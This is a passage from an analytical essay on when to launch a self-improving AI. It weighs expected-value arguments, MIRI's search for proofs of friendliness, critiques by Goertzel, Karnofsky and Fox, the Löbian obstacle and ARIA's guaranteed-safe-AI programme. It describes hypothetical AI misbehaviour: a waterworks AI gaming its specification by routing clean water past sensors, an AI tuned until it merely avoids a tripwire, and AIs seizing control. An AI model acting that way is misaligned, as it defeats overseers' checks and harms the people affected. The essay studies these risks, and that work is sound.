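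Good futures can also differ in value, which a scale of 0 and 1 doesn't capture. In another of the paper's examples, a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% less valuable for ever. Following the rule "Minimize existential risk!" would mean choosing the government, even though this lowers expected value by about four percentage points. Five per cent of the value of a billion-year future is equivalent to fifty million years, so if a delay required permanent harm to political institutions, the loss from that harm could be far greater than the loss from the delay itself.

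### Tiny probabilities

In the calculation about star systems, a one-in-$10^{22}$ chance decides whether humanity should survive. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, even a tiny chance of a large enough prize outweighs any certain good. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a choice between keeping a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people and taking a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Most people would refuse the gamble however good the prize, but maximizing expected value with no limit on value means taking it once the prize is more than a thousand times better than the utopia.

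Bostrom's paper is open to this worry because he says that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing. If so, someone could defend almost any delay by inventing a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk, and someone else could defend haste by inventing a slightly larger increase in risk from delay. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines a related objection, that effects on the far future may be so hard to predict that we should decide on short-term grounds.

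The objection is weak against the early years of the running example. A fall in risk from 50% to 45% involves ordinary probabilities, and whether an AI kills everyone soon after launch is a question about the near future. A future of only 100 years was enough to justify waiting fifteen. The objection is stronger against the later years. After year 37 the builders are working to remove the last percentage point of risk, and after about year 125 they are waiting to remove a risk of less than one in a million. That last wait is worthwhile only because they multiply the risk by a billion years. Someone who ignored risks below one in a thousand would stop after 59 years instead of 169.

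People can also make up the number of percentage points by which a delay would reduce the risk, and a large invented number is no better supported than a small one. If a delay would leave the risk unchanged, a billion-year future gives no reason to wait, and if it would raise the risk by one percentage point, Bostrom's calculation counts against waiting.

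## The Singularity Institute's case for waiting for a proof

Bostrom's calculation gives the value of a percentage point of safety, but a builder also has to know how many points a delay would add. From about 2008 to 2013, researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought most safety work would add almost none, while a full theory of friendliness would add many. They thought an AI built without such a theory would almost surely be unfriendly, but one built with it, and with a mathematical argument that the AI's goals would survive its own rewriting, would very probably be friendly. They therefore considered time to find the theory very valuable, even though the search might fail.

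Much of the argument's tidy form comes from its critics. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had once held the title of director of research at the Institute, complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and still had to construct the argument himself. The Institute also published no probabilities for it. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they did not see it as their job to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly.

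Individuals did give some numbers. Yudkowsky put the chance of disaster from an AI with improvised safeguards at close to 1. One forum participant thought more than 99% of self-improving AIs would be unfriendly. In a published conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Institute, put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster in "double digits", so at least 10%. His figure covers the whole chain of events, including whether anyone builds such an AI, so it is compatible with a much higher risk if one is launched.

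### A billion rewrites

Yudkowsky's pessimism came largely from the number of times a seed AI would rewrite itself. Suppose each change has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of corrupting the AI's goals, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive $N$ changes is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that makes a billion changes to itself. If one change in a million goes wrong, its original goals have practically no chance of surviving. If one in a billion does, they survive 37% of the time. A 95% chance of survival requires an error rate of about one in twenty billion, and to establish that rate by testing alone, the builders would have to observe some sixty billion changes without a failure.

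Yudkowsky wanted a single argument covering every change the AI might make to itself. If the argument were right, no change would corrupt the AI's goals, and the builders would take one risk, that the argument was wrong, rather than a new risk with each change. He and his colleagues thought this might be possible because code runs on computer chips, which behave almost perfectly predictably. They hoped to prove what the AI was trying to do, not that it would succeed. Similarly, nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have revealed that it was searching for winning positions.

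The Institute's researchers also expected a friendly AI to want to stay friendly. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he did not want people to die. An AI that can predict the effect of a change to its own code has the same reason to reject one that would corrupt its goals. The builders must therefore choose the right goals at the start. The researchers considered human values too complicated to write down as a list, and suggested that the AI might learn them by observing people, asking them questions and scanning their brains.

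The Gandhi argument weakens the calculation about a billion rewrites, though. If a friendly AI gets better at checking its own changes as it becomes more capable, its error rate should fall. If the first change carried a 1% risk and each later change carried half the risk of the one before, all billion together would carry only about a 2% risk. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster therefore requires either a steady error rate over the many changes or goals that are wrong from the start.

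### How long to look

The value of waiting for a proof depends on whether there is one to find. Let $f$ now stand for the chance that researchers can find a proof at all, and suppose that, if they can, they find it at a rate of 5% a year. Each fruitless year is then some evidence that they never will. After $t$ years without success, the chance that a proof is still there to be found is

$$f_t = \frac{f e^{-0.05t}}{f e^{-0.05t} + 1 - f}$$

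If $f$ starts at 50%, twenty fruitless years lower it to about 27%.

The builders also have an unproven AI that they could launch at any time. Its chance of being friendly is $d$, for default, and by assumption only a proof can improve it. A launch after a proof succeeds with probability $q$, which is 95% here because the proof could contain a mistake. Each year of waiting carries a 3.2% chance of losing everything, the combined rate of other catastrophes and rival launches in the running example.

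Now suppose the builders are about to give up, and consider waiting one more year. The chance that the year produces a proof is $0.05 f_t$, and a proof would raise their chance of success from $d$ to $q$. Against that, they have a 3.2% chance of losing the launch they could have made today, which would have succeeded with probability $d$. They should keep waiting as long as

$$0.05\, f_t\,(q-d) > 0.032\, d$$

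Looking one year ahead is enough, because $f_t$ only falls. Once waiting another year stops being worthwhile, it will not become worthwhile later.

If the unproven AI has a 10% chance of being friendly, the builders should wait until $f_t$ drops to about 7.5%, which takes 50 years. They have a 30% chance of finding a proof in that time and a 59% chance of losing everything first. In the remaining 11% of cases, they give up and launch without a proof. Overall, they succeed about 30% of the time, three times as often as if they launched today. If the unproven AI has a 50% chance of being friendly, waiting is worthwhile only when $f_t$ is above 71%. Because $f_t$ starts at 50%, they should launch at once.

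| Chance that the unproven AI is friendly | How long to wait for a proof | Chance of success with that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 29% |
| 10% | 50 years | 30% |
| 25% | 24 years | 32% |
| 40% | 3 years | 40% |
| 50% | no wait | 50% |

On these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the unproven AI has less than about a 42% chance of being friendly. The case for waiting therefore depends on believing that an AI built without a proof would probably be unfriendly. As its chance of being friendly falls, a proof would add more, and the builders stand to lose less by delaying to look for one.

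The running example also starts with a 50% risk at launch and a 3.2% yearly chance of interruption, but its best wait is between seven and eight years. This is because ordinary safety work lowers the risk by a tenth each year in the running example, while here it doesn't lower the risk until somebody completes the proof. Someone who is optimistic about ordinary safety work can therefore have a good reason to wait without believing in proofs.

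The 50% and the 5% are invented, and both may be generous. According to interview notes taken in February 2011 by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and was still laying the groundwork for a friendly AI project, which might later cost several million a year (Karnofsky 2011). Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI threatened human survival and that a friendly one would be enormously beneficial if it came first, but he doubted that the Institute's work would help. In a conversation with Tallinn, he compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part, and thought the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI might not apply to what people actually built. Tallinn replied that the work was like trying to defuse a bomb, so doing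 nothing was much worse. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that the steps meant to defuse it might be the most likely to set it off.

Lower values of $f$ make the wait much shorter. If the builders think there is only a 10% chance that a proof exists, they should stop waiting after about six years, even if an unproven AI is 90% likely to be unfriendly.

### A proof that might be wrong

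Karnofsky also doubted that a proof would make an AI safe. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces a passage in which he imagines that the Institute has a formal argument for its AI's friendliness, believes it to be airtight and has had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. He still puts the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI at over 90%. The formal goals might not match what the programmers meant, or might match it and still be catastrophic. The AI might also have good goals but a mistaken picture of the world, and the mistake might show only after the AI had changed the world a good deal. He admits that he has no tight argument for the figure. His main reason is that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

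The comparison with cryptography that he borrowed from Wei Dai, a regular participant in these discussions, has more evidence behind it. Cryptographers have spent decades proving systems secure, and they still find errors in their proofs and gaps in the definitions of security those proofs use. A cryptography research assistant in another discussion recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. Friendliness looks much harder to define than security, and the builders of a seed AI might not get decades of failures to learn from.

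Karnofsky's estimate allows a proof to raise the chance of success to 10% at most. At that figure, the builders should wait for a proof only if their unproven AI has less than about a 4% chance of being friendly. The reply he received was essentially the same argument, that a careful team may well fail but is still better than a careless one, which almost certainly will. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about whether careful theory is the best alternative to carelessness.

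Karnofsky thought it would be better to build AI that works like Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it but does not drive the car. Such a program could predict the results of different actions and report them, leaving the decision to its user. Tallinn considered such a system unstable, because someone could connect it to a simple program that kept querying it for the best way to reach some goal and then carried out the answers. Karnofsky agreed that it would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to seize power. Tallinn conceded that Friendliness theory would do little about that, but he thought it could help prevent the situation by making a friendly AI more likely to come first.

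A failed attempt at friendliness could also be worse than no attempt. *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft essay, argues that the most horrifying AIs may be the ones that are nearly friendly. An AI with no interest in people might merely kill them, but one that cares about them in a slightly wrong way might keep them alive in a condition nobody would want. For instance, it might cut a person's brain apart to satisfy the slightly different desires of each half. If 5% of launches after a proof ended like this and the rest succeeded, launching would be worse in expectation than an empty universe if each failure was more than 19 times as bad as a success is good. Nobody offered a way to estimate how common such near misses would be.

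### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AI with general intelligence. The Institute had helped fund it in 2008. When he wrote about his work in 2010, commenters told him that creating such an AI without a proof of friendliness amounted to killing everybody, and one hoped his project would fail. He called the belief behind these comments the "Scary Idea" and answered it in an essay that IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, also published.

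He identified four claims. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. Human values are so complex and fragile that an AI with roughly human values might quickly lose them. A "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion too sudden for people to stop, is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level. And a hard takeoff from an unproven design will very probably produce an AI with no respect for people's right to exist.

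Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows if you accept the claims. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but wasn't convinced, because great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other beings. He agreed much less with the other claims. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and taken many forms. He didn't expect a hard takeoff until an AI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person, and he expected the path to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff from an apparently friendly design was to end well.

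He gave no probabilities, but moderate ones are enough to support his position. If a hard takeoff had a 50% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of ending badly if it did happen, an unproven AI would turn out acceptably 75% of the time, assuming that AI without a takeoff does no lasting harm. That is far above the 42% at which waiting for a proof stops being worthwhile.

He also doubted that anyone could find a proof. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only through assumptions about physics, and physicists revise those. "Friendliness" is vague and shifting, so the builders might prove that an AI will pursue some goal without being able to write down the goal they want. He suspected that any AI running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much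 computing power to build. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a proof exists should wait for it only if the unproven AI has less than about a 7% chance of being friendly.

Goertzel planned to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study how they behave in order to develop a theory of AI ethics. Humanity would then decide what to do next. It might create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. He thought delay would do serious harm, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI could help to cure, and he doubted that unaided human minds could manage the other technologies they were developing. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, agreed with him that humanity was on a risky course in general (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel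 Dialogue, Part 1*).

Goertzel's critics focused on the claim that an AI would be unfriendly by default. He had complained that the Institute's supporters kept talking about random minds, although nobody would build an AI by picking a mind at random. *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft reply, accepted the complaint and tried to make the case without random minds. It argued that there is a very large chance of an unfriendly AI even if the builders give it goals that look friendly and a roughly human way of thinking, and raise it with care.

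In the forum discussion of his essay, one participant argued that intelligence beyond a certain level requires empathy, because an AI without it would miss out on the gains from long cooperation with people. Others pointed to psychopaths, who can be clever without empathy, and asked him how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium. The economic argument for cooperation is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But this assumes that trading takes little time or effort and that the stronger party cannot turn the weaker one into something more useful. A superintelligence might lose more by waiting for human replies than it gained from them, and might get more out of the atoms in a person's body than out of the person's work.

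Goertzel had also written that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. A forum commenter answered with a calculation. Suppose AI development is worth one unit if it goes well and minus a million if it ends humanity, and that if the Scary Idea is right, the chance of ending humanity is 1%. Going ahead is then worth about minus 10,000. Even someone who thinks the Scary Idea has only a 1% chance of being right should value going ahead at about minus 99. The commenter assumed that stopping to work on theory is worth zero, which is true only if nobody else builds the AI in the meantime and no other catastrophe happens. If stopping lets someone equally careless build it first, the risk hasn't been avoided.

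Whether Goertzel's experiments are safe depends on when a hard takeoff could begin. If it can't begin before an AI has plainly reached human level, then experiments with artificial toddlers carry almost no risk and improve everyone's estimate of $d$. If it could begin in an early system without warning, any experiment could start one. Since then companies have built many systems well beyond a robot butler, and none has had a hard takeoff, which supports his view that the early stages would be gradual. It is much weaker evidence about what happens once an AI can improve itself without people.

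### Fox's case for imperfect safeguards

Fox and Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, accepted more of the Institute's pessimism than Goertzel did but still wanted it to change its plan. Joshua Fox, the lead writer, expected other people to build messy AIs before anyone completed a theory, and those AIs would need whatever safety measures were available. He suggested ways to confine an AI before any intelligence explosion and to prevent bad interactions between its parts. Even a design backed by a proof would need such measures, because programmers would have to compromise and would make mistakes when they turned the mathematics into a working machine.

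He compared a theory with a 10% chance of achieving complete safety to a 40% chance of achieving a safeguard that works 40% of the time. The chance of a good outcome is 10% with the theory and 16% with the safeguard. If the other numbers stay the same, the safeguard is the better bet only if it works more than 25% of the time. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had seen many ideas that their inventors thought had a 40% chance of working and that he knew had no chance.

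Yudkowsky also argued that people overestimate safeguards because they stop thinking too early. Someone content with a 40% chance of safety never reaches the details that would reveal the flaw, so the real chance of disaster is close to 1, not 60%. He recommended isolating a small part of the problem and finding a solution you can know is correct. That is good advice on how to learn, and it fits his experience in 2002, when he found his earlier designs fatal on closer inspection. But closer inspection might also reveal fatal flaws in the theory. If people overestimate plans whose details they haven't worked out, the 10% estimate for complete safety should be lowered too.

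Fox argued that people are overconfident, so an intuitive estimate of a 99% chance of disaster really means about 70%. This correction raises an unproven AI's chance of being friendly from 1% to 30%. With the same 5% search and 3.2% yearly loss as before, that shortens the justified wait for a proof from 100 years to about 17.

He also thought researchers could pursue both approaches in parallel. If the two were independent, and the safeguard were needed only when the theory failed, the chance of a good outcome would be about 24%, higher than with either approach alone. Fox acknowledged that the Institute had few resources and that the people building messy AIs might be better placed to make them safe.

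Commenters on the essay discussed whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. The value of adding defences depends almost entirely on how closely their failures are linked. If each of three defences fails half the time, all three fail together only one time in eight when their failures are independent, but three are no better than one when they always fail together. One commenter, who argued for many levels of security, thought each layer should add something. Another expected a superhuman AI to find a single weakness that no human had thought of and that defeated all of them. Neither had evidence about how closely the failures would be linked.

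Yudkowsky accepted one use for safeguards. A tripwire, an automatic check that shuts the AI down if it starts doing something forbidden, could show the builders that their whole approach was wrong while they could still abandon it. He objected to builders who would fix the immediate problem and carry on. A tripwire would also have to survive the AI's rewriting of itself, which requires an AI that would rather be suspended and examined than keep running. He regarded building such an AI as a hard unsolved problem.

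What builders do after an alarm affects how likely their AI is to be friendly. Suppose 10% of unproven designs are friendly, and a tripwire catches 90% of the unfriendly ones and never stops a friendly one. Out of a hundred designs, ten friendly and nine unfriendly ones pass. Builders who abandon every design that trips the alarm and start again from scratch therefore have a 53% chance of ending up with a friendly AI. On the earlier numbers, that is high enough to make waiting for a proof pointless. But if they keep adjusting one design until the alarm stops, they may only have produced an AI that avoids the alarm, and the chance that it is friendly could still be close to 10%.

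### Losing the race

Like Legg, Fox expected the careful team to lose, because builders who accept imperfect methods have fewer requirements to meet. People at the Institute had told him that friendliness research would give the Institute an advantage, because it forces a team to settle fundamental design questions that any AI builder would have to answer. Fox doubted this. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, whose developers had implemented only toy versions. He argued that a practical AI based on the Institute's theory would have to depart just as far from the mathematics.

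A conversation about MIRI's strategy, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2013), also supported Fox. One participant said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, with a very different structure from anything designed for safety. A theory finished in time might therefore not fit the AI about to be launched. The Institute also worried about helping its rivals. In the February 2011 interview, its representatives were reluctant to patent or sell their discoveries, since anything useful for building AI in general could make an unfriendly one arrive sooner.

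A forum commenter compared the approaches by multiplying each one's chance of finishing first by its chance of a good outcome if it did. He thought the theory approach was many orders of magnitude less likely to finish first, and that any promising alternative had more than a 1% chance of going well, so he preferred the alternative. If the theory gives a 95% chance of a good outcome and the alternative gives 1%, the theory is the better choice as long as it is at least about one ninety-fifth as likely to finish first. Supporters of the Institute mostly disputed the 1%.

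How bad it is to lose the race depends on who wins. In the table above, a rival's launch is a total loss, even where the builders give their own unproven AI a 50% chance of being friendly. If the rival's AI is as likely to be friendly as theirs, being overtaken is no worse for them than launching their own. Only the 0.2% yearly chance of another catastrophe then counts against waiting, and even builders with a 50% chance should wait about 61 years. The optimist's reason to hurry therefore depends on thinking that a rival's AI is less likely to be friendly.

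Finding a proof might not end the race either. In one scenario posted on a forum, researchers complete the theory of friendliness in 2050 and everyone accepts it by 2070, but nobody can build an AI yet. By 2090 several governments can afford an AI without the safeguards, but they cannot afford a friendly one, which costs much more, until 2120. For those thirty years, each government has to refrain from launching an AI that might give it permanent control of the world.

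If the governments' combined chance of launching prematurely is 3% a year, and other catastrophes add 0.2%, the world has a 38% chance of reaching 2120 intact. With a 95% success rate after that, the chance of a friendly outcome is 36%, even though the proof has existed for seventy years. Keeping the chance of a premature launch below 10% over the whole period would require a combined rate under about 0.35% a year, or 0.07% for each of five governments.

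Another commenter thought this too pessimistic. If the theory showed that an AI without the safeguards would kill everyone, any team clever enough to build one would know that launching it was suicide. Well-funded projects would all use the safeguards, and only cranks without money would not. But proving that one design is friendly does not prove that the others are deadly. An AI that was friendly except that it gave 5% more weight to people with an even number of letters in their names would fail the proof but kill nobody. A government could therefore persuade itself that its cheaper AI was also harmless.

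A government might also want an AI that was friendly mainly to itself. Suppose its unproven AI has a 10% chance of working as intended. If the government cares about everyone equally, or trusts whoever launches in 2120 to share the benefits, it should wait, because waiting gives a 36% chance. If it counts only its own victory, and each of the five is equally likely to win in 2120, its chance falls from 10% to about 7% if it waits. An enforceable agreement to share the benefits would remove the incentive to launch early. Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted in 2010 that a treaty restricting AI would be easy to enforce, because the benefits and the competitive advantage would tempt countries to break it.

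## Whether time has produced proofs of friendliness

The calculations about waiting for a proof assumed an even chance that one exists and, if it does, a 5% chance of finding it each year. More than twenty years of work now bear on both numbers. As of October 2026, nobody has published a proof of friendliness for an AI that can rewrite itself, or for any of the large AI models now on sale. This is more discouraging if researchers have met an obstacle that more time won't remove than if too few people have tried for the lack of a proof to be strong evidence.

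### What a proof needs

To prove that an AI is safe, people first have to write a specification, which defines formally what behaviour is acceptable, and a world model, which describes formally how the AI's actions change its surroundings. The proof then shows that a particular program $A$, acting in a world that obeys the model $M$, meets the specification $S$:

$$M \vdash (A \text{ satisfies } S)$$

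A computer can check every step of such a proof, but not whether $S$ covers everything people care about, whether the real world behaves like $M$, or whether the actual machine is running $A$.

Suppose an AI runs a city's waterworks, and its builders prove that contamination readings will stay below the legal limit. The AI could meet this specification, $S$, by sending clean water past the sensors and dirty water to the houses. The proof is valid, but $S$ covers only the readings. So the builders rewrite $S$ to cover tap water and prove the new version. The AI then switches to a cheaper treatment chemical that dissolves lead from old pipes. The model, $M$, treats the pipes as inert, so in the model the water stays clean. The builders add the chemistry of the pipes and redo the proof, but a technician installs last month's version of the program, to which the proof doesn't apply.

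A more capable AI makes gaps in $S$ more dangerous, because it considers more plans and is more likely to find one that $S$ permits but the builders never imagined. Gaps in $M$ are unavoidable. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model must fit inside that world and leave most of it out. The same is true of its builders. For a seed AI, $M$ must also cover the AI itself and every later version.

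Proofs have worked well where the specification and the model are both small. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verified components such as seL4 held up when expert testers attacked the real systems that used them, including a manned helicopter. The specification for such a program contains rules like "one application cannot overwrite another's memory", and the model describes a computer chip. Even so, the proof of seL4, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about twenty person-years. A proof of friendliness would need a specification of what is good for people and a model of everything a superintelligence could do to them.

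### Why an AI can't simply trust its successor

Self-improvement adds a difficulty that an operating system doesn't have. Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action leads to its goal $G$. It considers replacing itself with a faster successor that has the same goal, reasons in the same system and follows the same rule. One would expect it to approve, but it can't:

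1. The AI can't predict what its successor will do, since a successor whose every move it could work out would be no improvement. It must therefore prove in general that whatever the successor does will lead to $G$.
2. It knows that the successor will take an action $b$ only after finding a proof in $T$ that $b$ leads to $G$.
3. To finish the argument, it must get from "$T$ proves that $b$ leads to $G$" to "$b$ leads to $G$". Writing $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", it needs a proof in $T$ of $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every such claim $\varphi$.
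4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules this out. If $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then $T$ also proves $\varphi$.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The AI can trust its successor's proof that $b$ leads to $G$ only if it could have proved $b$ safe without the successor. If $T$ could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove in particular that if 0 = 1 is provable in $T$, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove that 0 = 1, which would make it worthless.

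The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Logicians can construct a sentence $\psi$ that refers to its own provability:

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$$

Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. If $T$ proved $\psi$, it would also prove $\Box\psi$, and then $\varphi$ by the definition of $\psi$. This reasoning can be formalized in $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$. Combined with the assumption, this gives $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is just $\psi$. So $T$ proves $\psi$, and therefore $\Box\psi$, and therefore $\varphi$.

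In 2013, Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a draft they had refined with other researchers at two workshops. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve the construction of agents very like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They called the problem that the theorem creates for such agents the "Löbian obstacle".

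The simplest way around this obstacle is to give each AI a stronger formal system than its successor. If the first AI has an extra axiom stating that whatever $T$ proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses $T$. But that successor can approve only an AI with a still weaker system. A seed AI could start with enough extra axioms for a billion rewrites, but each new version would be able to justify less reasoning than the one before. Some constructions that avoid this decline have another fault, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An AI that must press a button at some point can put it off because it can prove that its successor will press it. Every successor can do the same, so none of them ever presses the button.

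The obstacle rules out one natural design, an AI that checks all its successors with its own logic, but it doesn't make a proof of friendliness impossible. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite, so that new parts can think but only the old ones can act. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later post about this research, similarly preferred to keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and let the AI become powerful beneath it. Such limits might still allow a very capable AI, but they give up some of the unrestricted self-improvement that defines a seed AI, and a rival might not accept them.

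### From proof to approximate trust

Most later work aims to replace proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The procedure treats the probabilities as prices and adjusts them so that no trader with a feasible strategy could make unlimited profits by betting against them. The researchers proved that, over time, the procedure comes to treat its later probabilities as better informed than its current ones. It also comes to assign a high probability to the claim that no proof up to a very great length will derive a contradiction from its axioms.

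This was progress on self-trust, but it was far from a safe seed AI. The results hold in the limit and give no useful bound on how long the trust takes to become reliable. The procedure also needs an impractical amount of computing power, and it only forms beliefs, without choosing actions or designing successors. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* lists a post called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

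In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study how agents choose actions. Their agents maximise expected utility and don't demand proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them. The first result is for an agent that chooses all at once what to do in every situation, which is called a complete policy. It assumes that success depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without the rewrite, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The three call this "not very satisfying", because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later version whose decisions it can't predict.

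Their second result lets the agent decide case by case, but it requires the agent's separate decisions to fit together well. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Both results also leave out the main reason a seed AI would rewrite itself, which is to think better. In their model, a rewrite changes what the agent does in particular situations but not how well it reasons. They present the results as sketches and think that such theorems "have a long way to go" before anyone can draw much practical advice from them.

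Other researchers have changed the logic or the standard of trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and presents two logics that avoid the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses programs that make revisable estimates from mathematical arguments, and describes it as plausible that such a program could trust itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats full certification of a successor as impossible and requires only approximate trust over a limited period.

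Approximate trust may be the best anyone can get, but it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about a billion rewrites. None of this work gives an error rate for a real system, let alone one low enough for the AI's goals to survive that many rewrites.

### MIRI's verdict on its own research

MIRI projected a budget of between $6.4 million and $7.4 million for 2020, more than ten times its yearly spending in early 2011. In December 2020, its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" in the new research directions it had started in 2017, which had most excited its leaders. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described "less concrete progress than we expected" and announced that MIRI was scaling this work back. *2020 Updates and Strategy* also quotes Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who wrote that the research had "at this point, largely failed", since neither he nor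 Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

Soares was writing about the research directions MIRI began in 2017, most of which it had kept private, rather than giving MIRI's verdict on proofs of friendliness. Work on the older questions about self-reference and rational agents continued, but MIRI had moved much of its effort away from them in 2017, which suggests that its leaders no longer expected them to produce a solution soon enough. Its 2020 statements show that the newer directions hadn't produced one either. The statements are evidence that one small organisation, with the people most committed to the idea, could not find a promising route in about two decades, but they aren't evidence that no route exists.

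### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, revived the idea of proof in a different form. Under its proposal, an AI's builders write a world model and a safety specification, and a verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in the model. The certificate may give a probability instead of a certainty, such as an upper limit on the chance of serious harm. In the version Dalrymple developed, a "gatekeeper" lets a powerful AI's proposals reach the world only if they come with such a certificate.

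The gatekeeper avoids much of the Löbian obstacle because it can stay the same while the AI behind it changes. The AI doesn't have to verify its successors, since the gatekeeper checks whatever they propose. The difficulty now lies in the world model, which has to cover everything the proposals might affect. The approach also works only if the AI can't influence the world except through the gatekeeper.

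Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that a proof about the physical world can be no better than the approximations it starts from. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a far better model of the human body than biologists have, and detailed measurements of the bodies in question. Supporters can answer that a cautious model is enough if it overstates the danger, just as an engineer can show that a bridge is safe without knowing the weight of every lorry. But engineers know roughly how heavy lorries get, whereas nobody knows how much caution is enough for a superintelligence acting on biology or politics, and a gatekeeper that assumed the worst would reject almost everything.

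The largest test of the proposal so far has been a programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the programme's funding as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, had separate parts for mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications such as energy grids. It was meant to show that powerful AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that such AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

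In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning part just before applications for its second phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI companies would soon provide most of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would more likely than not have chosen no team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, nearly a third of the total, mainly to the mathematical tools.

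ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. By August 2026, ARIA listed the machine-learning part as cancelled. The tools are fully funded, a call for cybersecurity projects closed on 1 July, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from internet attacks.

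ARIA made these changes because AI was advancing faster than expected, so they don't show that the mathematics failed. But they are evidence against proofs arriving in time. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA had also assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and it now considers that assumption false. The remaining work is closer to the work on seL4 than to a proof of friendliness. A verified firewall might make other catastrophes less likely during a delay and make it harder for a badly designed AI to seize control of important systems, but it wouldn't improve the AI's goals.

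### When AI writes the proofs

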